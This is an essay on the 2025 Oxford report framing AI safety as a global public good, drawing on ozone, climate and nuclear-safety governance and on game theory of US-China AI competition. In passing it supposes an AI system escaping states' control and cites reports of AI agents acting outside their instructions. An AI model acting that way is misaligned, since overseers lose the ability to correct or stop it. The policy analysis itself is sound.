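# Lessons from climate, nuclear and global health governance in the 2025 report on AI safety as a global public good by Elisabeth Siegel, Kayla Blomquist and colleagues

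## The report and its public-good reasoning

A global public good benefits people worldwide. Nobody can withhold it from any country, and one country's use of it doesn't leave less for the rest. A stable climate is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI safety is one too. They use "AI safety" to mean measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, including biased decisions and privacy violations today and longer-term threats to human agency. They look for lessons in three older fields of international cooperation: climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

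Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, both of the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contributed equally to the report. Their fourteen co-authors include Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative; Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety; Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington; Jing Zhao of Tsinghua University; and Kai Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to a note at the front, authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so a given claim may not be Siegel's own view.

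According to Siegel's profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, her doctoral research covers security-oriented narratives about AI, US-China relations, and why state leaders fund AI and bring it into critical state functions. The report briefly notes that framing AI safety as a national security issue can bring it more attention and money, but may narrow the range of risks people consider and make international collaboration harder.

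Blomquist and colleagues say three times that they recommend no specific policy. They end instead with a research agenda of nearly thirty questions, one of which is how far the global public goods framing has driven collective action. That question is largely about the past, so the records of climate, nuclear and health cooperation are the obvious places to look for an answer.

### Four statements from 2024

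Four groups had already applied the language of public goods to AI between July and September 2024, and the report compares what they meant by it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens them to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, argues that AI safety is a global public good because the risks of AI are global. It proposes emergency agreements between national AI safety authorities, international funds for research on safety and verification, and a rule that developers present a safety case (a quantitative argument that a system is safe) before deploying the most capable models. It also suggests that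 countries could make market access conditional on compliance.

Twenty-one researchers and policy experts, including Brian Tse, signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later that month. Blomquist and colleagues read it as treating scientific knowledge as the public good, but the text doesn't quite support that. The phrase appears in the third of ten points, "Fostering AI as a global public good", which is about AI systems that improve health and education and respect human rights. A separate point covers scientific cooperation and doesn't mention public goods.

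A Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, had appeared in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues say it treats the capacity to govern AI as the shared resource, and safety as one component of governance alongside reliability and fairness. (Two of the people named on it, K. Jia and J. Zhao, appear to be Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, co-authors of the 2025 report.) The last of the four is the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an advisory body whose members served in a personal capacity. They called for an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network and a global fund. In the sentence that Blomquist and colleagues quote from it, "global public good" refers to pooled scientific knowledge, but they read the document as a whole as covering institutions and infrastructure too.

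So the term "public good" had been applied to safety, AI itself, governance and science, which do not share the same properties. A company can put an AI model behind a paywall and a government can restrict its export, but the benefit of keeping AI systems under control is hard to limit to one country.

### Types of goods and the free-rider problem

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from benefiting. Blomquist and colleagues give international examples for each of the four combinations:

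| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks, Antarctic resources | Public good: a stable climate, disease eradication, a low risk of world-scale war |

Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is a public good for two reasons. AI risks cross borders, so protection against them does too. Safety research also tends to spread, because researchers have usually posted their papers openly and shared their code. The second reason is weaker, since companies are free to stop sharing. The report also concedes that much of what safety research needs, such as computing power, funding and specialised talent, is both rivalrous and excludable.

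If a good reaches everyone whether or not they paid, each party has a reason to free-ride by letting others pay. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. States have the same incentive. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains why free-riding is harder to overcome between countries than inside them. A government can tax its citizens to pay for defence and jail those who refuse, but no body above the states has that power, so any arrangement between them has to give each member a reason to stay.

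As an invented example, suppose ten countries can each pay 5 for a safety measure that gives every country, including the payer, a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and comes out 5 ahead. But a country that refuses saves 5 and loses only 1 in benefits, so refusing leaves it 4 better off whatever the others do. All ten therefore refuse and end up with zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Blomquist and colleagues see one in AI, where a state may hold back on safety for fear that its rivals will put their resources into offensive AI or economic advantage.

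If one of the ten gains 6 from its own measure instead of 1, it will spend the 5 whatever the others do, because it still comes out 1 ahead. The other nine then benefit without spending anything. Mancur Olson, who wrote the classic work on the subject, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called this a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough to supply a good regardless of what others contribute. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this part in AI, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect everyone else.

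For a good that countries either get whole or not at all, Barrett compares the cost with the benefit to the country that gains most. If that benefit exceeds the cost, somebody will probably supply the good, quite possibly that country alone. If it is less than the cost but the benefits to all countries together exceed the cost, they have to pool their money, as European states did for CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

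A privileged member only partly solves the problem, though. In the example, it buys one measure but not the other nine, even though each of those is still worth twice its cost. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that rival great powers acting alone may push each other into a race and lose some of the safety their separate efforts had produced. They note that the states with the most advanced AI are now competing with each other.

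### Three routes to supply

Each country's measure in that example added to a common total, but not every public good works by addition. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally taken the supply of a public good to be the sum of what each member of a community produces, and he set two other rules beside it. If xᵢ is the contribution of party i and X is the amount that everyone ends up with, the three rules are:

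- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ

Barrett applied the same three routes to goods that countries share, in his chapter for the Task Force and again in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Blomquist and colleagues cite neither Barrett nor Hirshleifer for the routes, but they cite the Task Force's main report, *Meeting Global Challenges* (2006), for their examples of public goods. They call the routes aggregate effort, weakest link and single best shot, and assign some AI work to each.

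Aggregate effort covers the joint development of standards for assessing safety. Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues argue that participation has to be broad, as it had to be in regulating chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because AI developers will otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Barrett describes a similar shift in pollution control, where cuts by one group of countries move polluting production to another.

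Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues assign to the weakest-link route basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, on the model of disease surveillance. If nine countries protect themselves at level 9 and one at level 2, everyone has protection at level 2. Raising one of the nine to level 10 would not change this, but raising the tenth country to level 3 would raise everyone's protection to level 3. The nine would therefore do better to spend any additional money on protection in that country. Anomaly (2009) draws the same lesson in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, arguing that goods of this kind give each nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others.

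Breakthroughs are single-best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, and techniques for robustness, which is reliable behaviour under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. With the numbers just used, a best-shot good would give everyone level 9, and the country at level 2 would not hold the others back. They therefore suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems and making sure that other countries can use the solutions.

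The rules also affect how tempting it is to free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. In a weakest-link game, a player who contributes less than the rest lowers the supply for everyone, including that player. In a best-shot game, one contribution is enough, so everybody can wait for somebody else to make it. This waiting does little harm if one country gains more from the good than its whole cost, so best-shot goods can still be easy to supply. For AI, then, much depends on whether any single government or company values a safety breakthrough that highly.

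The three routes explain less about whether a public good gets supplied than the report may suggest. Barrett treats the supply rule as one of four dimensions of a public good, along with the number of countries that share it, whether it comes in increments or as a whole, and how the costs and benefits fall on each country. He also considers the differences between countries and the design of the institution. Two goods can follow the same rule and fare very differently. The ozone layer and the climate both depend on the sum of everyone's cuts, but in 2006 he counted the first as a spectacular success and the second as a failure. He also insists that we can choose the institutions but not the nature of the good. Blomquist and colleagues write of selecting and combining the three "approaches", which makes them sound more optional than they are. If the danger comes from the least careful developer,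 choosing a best-shot approach will not change where it comes from.

### The good and the tools that supply it

To extend the idea from older fields to AI, Blomquist and colleagues compare climate, global peace and pandemic prevention in their Table 2. For each, they name a core good (stable environmental conditions, global stability and security, and conditions that support human health), what people need access to, what they need freedom from, and why the good is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. The last column lists tools for supplying each good. It has only one entry for climate, agreements to reduce emissions, but many for peace, including peacekeeping forces, arms control treaties and early warning systems.

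The most useful feature of the table is probably its separation of the good from the tools for producing it. A safe world may be a public good even when the means of producing it are private property. For example, one company can own a method for testing AI models, and a government may want to keep that method from rivals even though sharing it would make AI safer for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether some things, such as scientific understanding of AI, are part of the good or tools for producing it. Their table also applies the distinction inconsistently. It lists vaccines and medical treatments, which people can hoard and run out of, under what the good provides, and lists "disease prevention" among the tools.

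A further table does the same for AI, with seven candidate goods, three of which came out of a workshop in December 2024. They range from technical safety to human agency and "beneficial AI systems". Some stretch the concept of a public good a long way. For example, the entry for the non-excludability of development infrastructure is "Basic AI capabilities available to all", which is a goal that somebody would have to achieve and pay for. Anomaly made a similar complaint about Barrett, who had extended the concept to human rights and to bans on some kinds of cloning. Anomaly thinks the framework works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. Avoiding a catastrophic AI failure easily meets that standard, but "beneficial AI systems" does not, because governments disagree about what is beneficial.

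The executive summary names nuclear safety as one of the three sources of lessons, but Table 2 has no row for it. The peace row includes arms control treaties, but these don't deal with reactor safety. Blomquist and colleagues discuss nuclear safety mainly in one passage, which cites nuclear power, aviation and food as fields where safety rules began at local, national or regional level and later became international. They give each industry one sentence, and the accident at Three Mile Island is the only nuclear event they mention. From these examples they derive their "graduated approach", which proposes developing AI safety rules at local, national and regional level first and then basing global rules on them.

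## Climate and ozone agreements

Blomquist and colleagues use the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, as an example of aggregate effort. It needed both the countries that made CFCs and the countries that bought them. For AI, they use the term "regulatory flight" to describe developers moving to places with lighter rules. They treat climate change more as a warning, because countries hesitate to pay for emission cuts that benefit everyone. Developing countries also feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. The UN climate convention of 1992 addressed this fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts. Blomquist and colleagues expect poorer countries to have the same fear about AI safety rules.

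Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues don't discuss why governments dealt with CFCs so much better than with carbon dioxide. Much of the reason is the way the treaties were designed.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At first, industrialised countries only had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

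Each country reports its production plus imports minus exports, with every chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Few companies made CFCs, so these figures were fairly easy to collect, and scientists can check them against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

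Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer members also agreed to pay the additional costs of switching, through a Multilateral Fund that has since spent billions of dollars. China and India joined only after that.

Substitutes were feasible, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell them. Some of them, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs as well.

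The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, then stopped selling to them, and later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics, but decided it wasn't practical. A company that moved its CFC factory to a non-member would therefore have lost most of its customers, which prevented regulatory flight. Every UN member state has since joined.

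### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also set binding targets, requiring industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. But developing countries had no targets, and the treaty placed no new limits on trade with non-members. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus a 30 per cent penalty, in the next period, but it could avoid this by withdrawing. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew when it was far off its target.

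Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. Nobody can penalise it for falling short. In his slide presentation *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett doubts that reviewing pledges achieves much. He cites an experiment he ran with Astrid Dannenberg, in which players set a target for their group, made pledges and then decided what to contribute. A review process led them to set higher targets and indirectly to pledge more, but they contributed no more than players without one. They gave less than they had pledged, though more than pure self-interest would predict.

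CFCs also warm the climate, and according to figures Barrett cites, the Montreal Protocol cut greenhouse gas emissions four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. He calls the Montreal Protocol the best climate agreement so far.

### Turning free-riding into coordination

Barrett blames the failure on negotiators who "over and over again" treated climate as a prisoner's dilemma and relied on voluntary contributions. He thinks the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it "coordinates behavior". He doesn't explain how in the slides, but in his books he gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions, which turned the free-rider problem into a coordination game, where each party prefers to cooperate if enough others do.

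In the ten-country example from the previous section, a contributor pays 5 and gets back 1, so a country saves 4 by staying out. Suppose the contributors form a treaty and each member restricts trade with outsiders, costing every outsider 0.6 per member. Once seven countries have joined, an outsider loses 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, more than the 4 it saves.

| Other countries that have joined | Result of staying out | Result of joining |
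|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 5 |

There are now two stable outcomes: either no country has joined and none wants to be first, or all ten have joined and none wants to leave. Moving from the first to the second is hard, but a treaty can help by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

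Unlike the sanction in the example, real trade restrictions also hurt the members that impose them, so members may not carry out the threat. Restricting trade in one family of chemicals was cheap, but a similar restriction for carbon dioxide would affect almost all trade, because almost everything countries sell to each other takes energy to produce.

American self-interest, as well as the trade restrictions, helped the ozone agreement succeed. American estimates in the 1980s put the benefit of the CFC cuts to the United States, mostly from avoided skin cancers, far above their cost, even if the country acted alone. This made the United States close to the privileged member that Olson described. The history doesn't show that a trade sanction could have produced the same result if the largest producer had been better off without a treaty.

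For climate, Barrett recommends smaller coordination treaties alongside the Paris Agreement, for instance on shipping, aluminium production, electric cars and electricity transmission.

### Whether AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma

Like Blomquist and colleagues, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. In Root's model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November by the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries.

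Which of these is right depends on the payoffs. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives simple payoffs for a nuclear arms race. A state loses 1 by building weapons, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

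Suppose the AI system might escape the states' control, and any attempt to build it, by one state or both, brings each an expected loss of 2. A state that builds alone now ends up with −1 and its rival with −4, and if both build, each ends up with −3. Each state does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0 against −1) and to build if its rival builds (−3 against −4), so this is a coordination game even without sanctions. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt, the best-known game of this kind, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone.

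With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. In general, if the expected loss from an accident is c, that chance must be above 1/c. At c = 4, anything over 25 per cent is enough. At c = 1 or below, even certainty is not enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Martin and Kelly's conclusion can therefore hold if both governments think the danger is large. It fails if either thinks the danger is small, because that government will build anyway and the other, expecting this, will build too.

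Even when two governments are both worried, each needs to know something about what the other is doing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

### A quantity, a sanction and a substitute

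Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, and the nearest equivalent in AI is probably the computing power used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on this measure. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴. The limit for post-training, further training of an existing model, would be 10²³. The rules would cover computing clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Leading models had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2022, so the draft would forbid much of what companies already do, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave industry years to phase out CFCs.

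Computing power is also a worse measure than tonnes of CFC, because the same amount of computation can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, while a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. As methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result, so a fixed limit gets looser every year. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits, an approach that doesn't depend on a single number.

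Access to chips and to large markets are the obvious candidates for the trade sanction. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. This differs from the Montreal Protocol, where the same restrictions applied to every outsider and a country could escape them by joining. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 because China is a rival, and China can't get those restrictions lifted by adopting safety rules, so they give it no reason to act on safety.

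The countries with the most to restrain are also the hardest to sanction. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. In the ten-country example every member can hurt an outsider equally, but here most countries could join and still have little effect on the United States or China. The Netherlands and Taiwan perhaps have the most leverage, because their companies make essential chipmaking machines and the most advanced chips, respectively. But it's hard to imagine either using that leverage against the United States. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains, in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles.

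Regulatory flight would also be harder to stop. Customs officers could find CFCs in a refrigerator, but an AI company can sell its services across borders from wherever it trains its models. Goods made with the help of an unsafe model also look like any other goods, the same problem that defeated the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs.

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food, and another gas did that job just as well. Safer AI could be a similar substitute in many commercial products, where a narrower or better-tested system could replace a risky one. A company that sold such systems might welcome strict rules, as DuPont eventually did. But governments that compete over advanced AI want the capability itself, partly for military use, and a less capable system is no substitute for a state that wants the most capable one in the world.

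For these reasons, AI resembles the ozone case less than the label "aggregate effort" suggests. The comparison works better for shared technical standards, where countries gain by doing the same thing, than for limits on the most capable systems.

### Who owes what

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in framing AI safety as a global public good. People now usually treat safety as the responsibility of the leading developers and the states that host them, which gives those parties a clear moral reason to act. If safety becomes everybody's responsibility, they can more easily wait for others to act. Companies may also invest less in safety research if they are expected to bear the costs and share the results.

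Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues also draw on postcolonial critics of climate governance, who argue that rules that look neutral can act as tools of economic control. For example, a treaty may hold all countries equally responsible for a problem that some did far more to cause. According to *Climate Change and Society* (2015), a book quoted in the report, the global North has used more than three times its share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have contributed less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

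Kyoto set no targets for developing countries, so the complaint about uniform responsibility doesn't fit it. Criticism of who shaped the rules and who kept their promises is more convincing. Blomquist and colleagues cite an account of the Paris talks in which powerful states pushed to weaken binding commitments that mattered to smaller, more vulnerable states. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but reached that sum only in 2022.

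Differentiated duties could partly address both criticisms. If each country's obligations grew with its share of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of them would fall on the United States and China, and neither could avoid specific obligations by citing a general duty. Poorer countries could get later deadlines and money for testing and training staff. Some critics reply that safe AI would make every economy so much richer that the division of costs hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues reject this because countries with no say now could miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

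The details of how a treaty treats poorer countries matter a great deal. The Montreal Protocol gave them more time and help but still required them to give up CFCs in the end. Kyoto set them no targets and no date for getting any. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound only rich countries, and about a decade later China became the largest emitter without a Kyoto target. An AI agreement with fixed lists of leaders and followers would probably go out of date sooner than Kyoto did. It would be better to tie a country's duties to what developers are building there than to its income.

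Giving poorer countries extra time to comply is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Ten more years of CFC use in a small country added little to global emissions. But if a country with a large data centre had ten years without safety rules, one dangerous system developed there could harm everyone, and the exemption would attract developers who wanted to avoid the rules. Poorer countries therefore need help to meet the AI safety standard now.

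A fairer division of costs does not give anyone a vote either. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would govern by unanimous agreement. This makes it very clear who is accountable, but the postcolonial critics object to this sort of arrangement. Since treaties bind states, governments would still have to pass laws imposing the duties on their own companies.

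### Who takes part

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, write in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that 170 countries came. They want a trust fund to pay for poorer participants, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The fear that safety will come at the expense of development evidently arises in AI talks as well as climate talks.

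The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States had been the only country to push back at the UN in September 2025, where the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China strongly supported a global framework.

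Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot impose binding limits on either country. It finds more promise in Costa Rica's proposal for common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by 2027. These are the kind of coordination tasks Barrett recommends, since each country gains from using the same terms as the others. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

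Elsewhere, countries have tended to gather around either the United States or China. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the United States promoted its AI exports and China sent a vice minister, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners to its June summit, where its leaders had lunch with AI executives. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of that month. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them Western and few African. The two powers still agree on some things. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies in September, covering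 topics such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention that month. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so in December 2026 the country is still legally a party to the convention. The order did not include the Montreal Protocol.

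## Nuclear safety cooperation

Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues draw mainly on nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities. Non-proliferation, which keeps more states from getting nuclear weapons, and arms control, which limits the weapons that states already have, are separate fields with their own treaties. Safety and non-proliferation are easy to confuse because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on both. Its inspectors check, under binding agreements, that states aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons, but its safety standards are mostly advice.

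Blomquist and colleagues base their graduated approach partly on Three Mile Island, a reactor accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. They say the accident led to US reforms that eventually contributed to international standards. They trace similar developments in aviation to concerns about particular airlines, and in food safety to local contamination outbreaks.

Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues see several advantages in starting this way with AI. Many AI risks appear first in one place, for example in a power grid that relies on a badly tested system, and rules against them may reduce global risks too. Governments can use agencies they already have. It is also clearer who is responsible than when everyone treats a problem as global from the start.

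### The order of events

| Year | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Governments set up the IAEA | American plans to spread civilian nuclear technology under supervision |
| 1974 | The IAEA starts a full set of safety standards for power plants | Growth of the industry |
| 1979 | American nuclear companies set up a peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
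| 1986 | States adopt conventions on notification and assistance | Chernobyl, April 1986 |
| 1989 | Operators around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Chernobyl |
| 1994 | States adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, and concern about other Soviet-designed reactors |
| 2015 | Members of that convention adopt a non-binding declaration | Fukushima, March 2011 |

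The IAEA was founded 22 years before the Three Mile Island accident and was already writing standards for power plants when it happened. Still, Blomquist and colleagues are right that much of the content of those standards came from the experience of countries that already had reactors and regulators.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The companies founded INPO that December, partly in response to this failure to share experience.

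WANO adopted INPO's methods, so the American reforms influenced international practice, but only ten years later, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl.

After the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a government to tell others promptly about an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. Negotiators could work quickly because IAEA experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

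### Peer review

In a review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a team from other companies' plants spends two or three weeks at a nuclear plant. They watch staff work, interview them and tell the managers what to improve. WANO keeps the report confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit problems but means the public can't use the reviews to judge whether a plant is safe.

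Every three years, each member country of the Convention on Nuclear Safety writes a report on the safety of its civilian power plants. Other members send written questions, and they all discuss the answers in Vienna. The process involves no plant inspections, and a poor report carries no penalty. Under the convention, a country should close a plant it can't make safe enough, but it can consider its energy supply and economy when deciding when to do so.

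Ukraine kept the last reactor at Chernobyl running until 2000 and agreed to close it only after rich countries promised money. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia committed to closing older Soviet-designed reactors as part of joining the European Union. In both cases, criticism from other governments was not enough to get the reactors closed.

INPO had more influence over its members. It scores each plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the scores when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, can also shut a plant down. American nuclear companies also had little reason to hide good practice from each other, because most sold electricity in separate areas. Like nuclear companies, AI companies would suffer if an accident at one of them turned the public against the whole industry. But they compete for the same customers, and a good safety technique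 may be a commercial secret.

### Gradual growth or reaction to disaster

Technical standards for nuclear safety developed fairly gradually, while the main binding commitments came after Chernobyl. The graduated approach therefore describes the standards better than it describes the treaties.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) of Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may be possible only after a crisis. According to them, Chernobyl forced governments to accept binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the IAEA helped by giving governments a place to negotiate. The United States and China now put national advantage ahead of cooperation on AI. Better-designed summits won't change that, but a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over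 an AI system might.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a crisis does not guarantee an agreement. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. By contrast, the financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once and strengthened existing institutions. The crisis also hurt poorer countries, which had little say in the new banking rules.

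The response to the Fukushima accident is another warning. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. The United States and others opposed this, and the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases in which a crisis had already happened, so their evidence can't show that a crisis is necessary. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample because, although the ozone hole alarmed people, governments acted mainly to prevent harm that scientists had predicted. The argument for preparation is stronger. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on "red lines" that AI must not cross, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and setting up back-channels between governments. The voluntary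 guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were similar preparation for the Chernobyl conventions.

AI may change too quickly for safety rules to expand gradually from local to global. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect ten years after Chernobyl, but reactors run for decades, so it still applied to many that had been running in 1986. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so rules that took ten years would apply to systems very different from those that prompted them. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that adding safety measures will probably be much harder after deployment than before, which is another reason not to build global rules slowly.

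Waiting for a disaster is also riskier than it was with reactors. Chernobyl did enormous damage, but governments could still respond, and instruments in other countries could detect the radiation. A serious AI failure might be harder to trace to its cause, and people might not regain control of an AI system once they lost it. However, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers much faster than an engineer can rebuild a reactor. It can't do this if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers the model uses to compute its output).

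Less serious incidents may prompt some action first, as Three Mile Island did. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, strengthening calls for independent checks on AI companies.

### The safety-capability paradox

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced technical capabilities and safety research can also make AI more capable. For example, interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can make the model easier to oversee but can also help developers build more powerful and riskier applications. A government may therefore hesitate to share such work with a rival. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting capability research as safety research,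 a practice called "safety-washing".

Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that developers can clearly separate from capability research:

- tools that detect harmful content or discrimination
- testing protocols and evaluation frameworks for safety properties
- organisational measures, such as plans for responding to incidents
- tools for auditing and explaining what AI systems do
- basic features such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls

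They consider other work tightly coupled with capabilities:

- alignment research that requires an understanding of advanced AI
- evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning
- reliability improvements that also raise performance
- scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check), which may advance general capabilities

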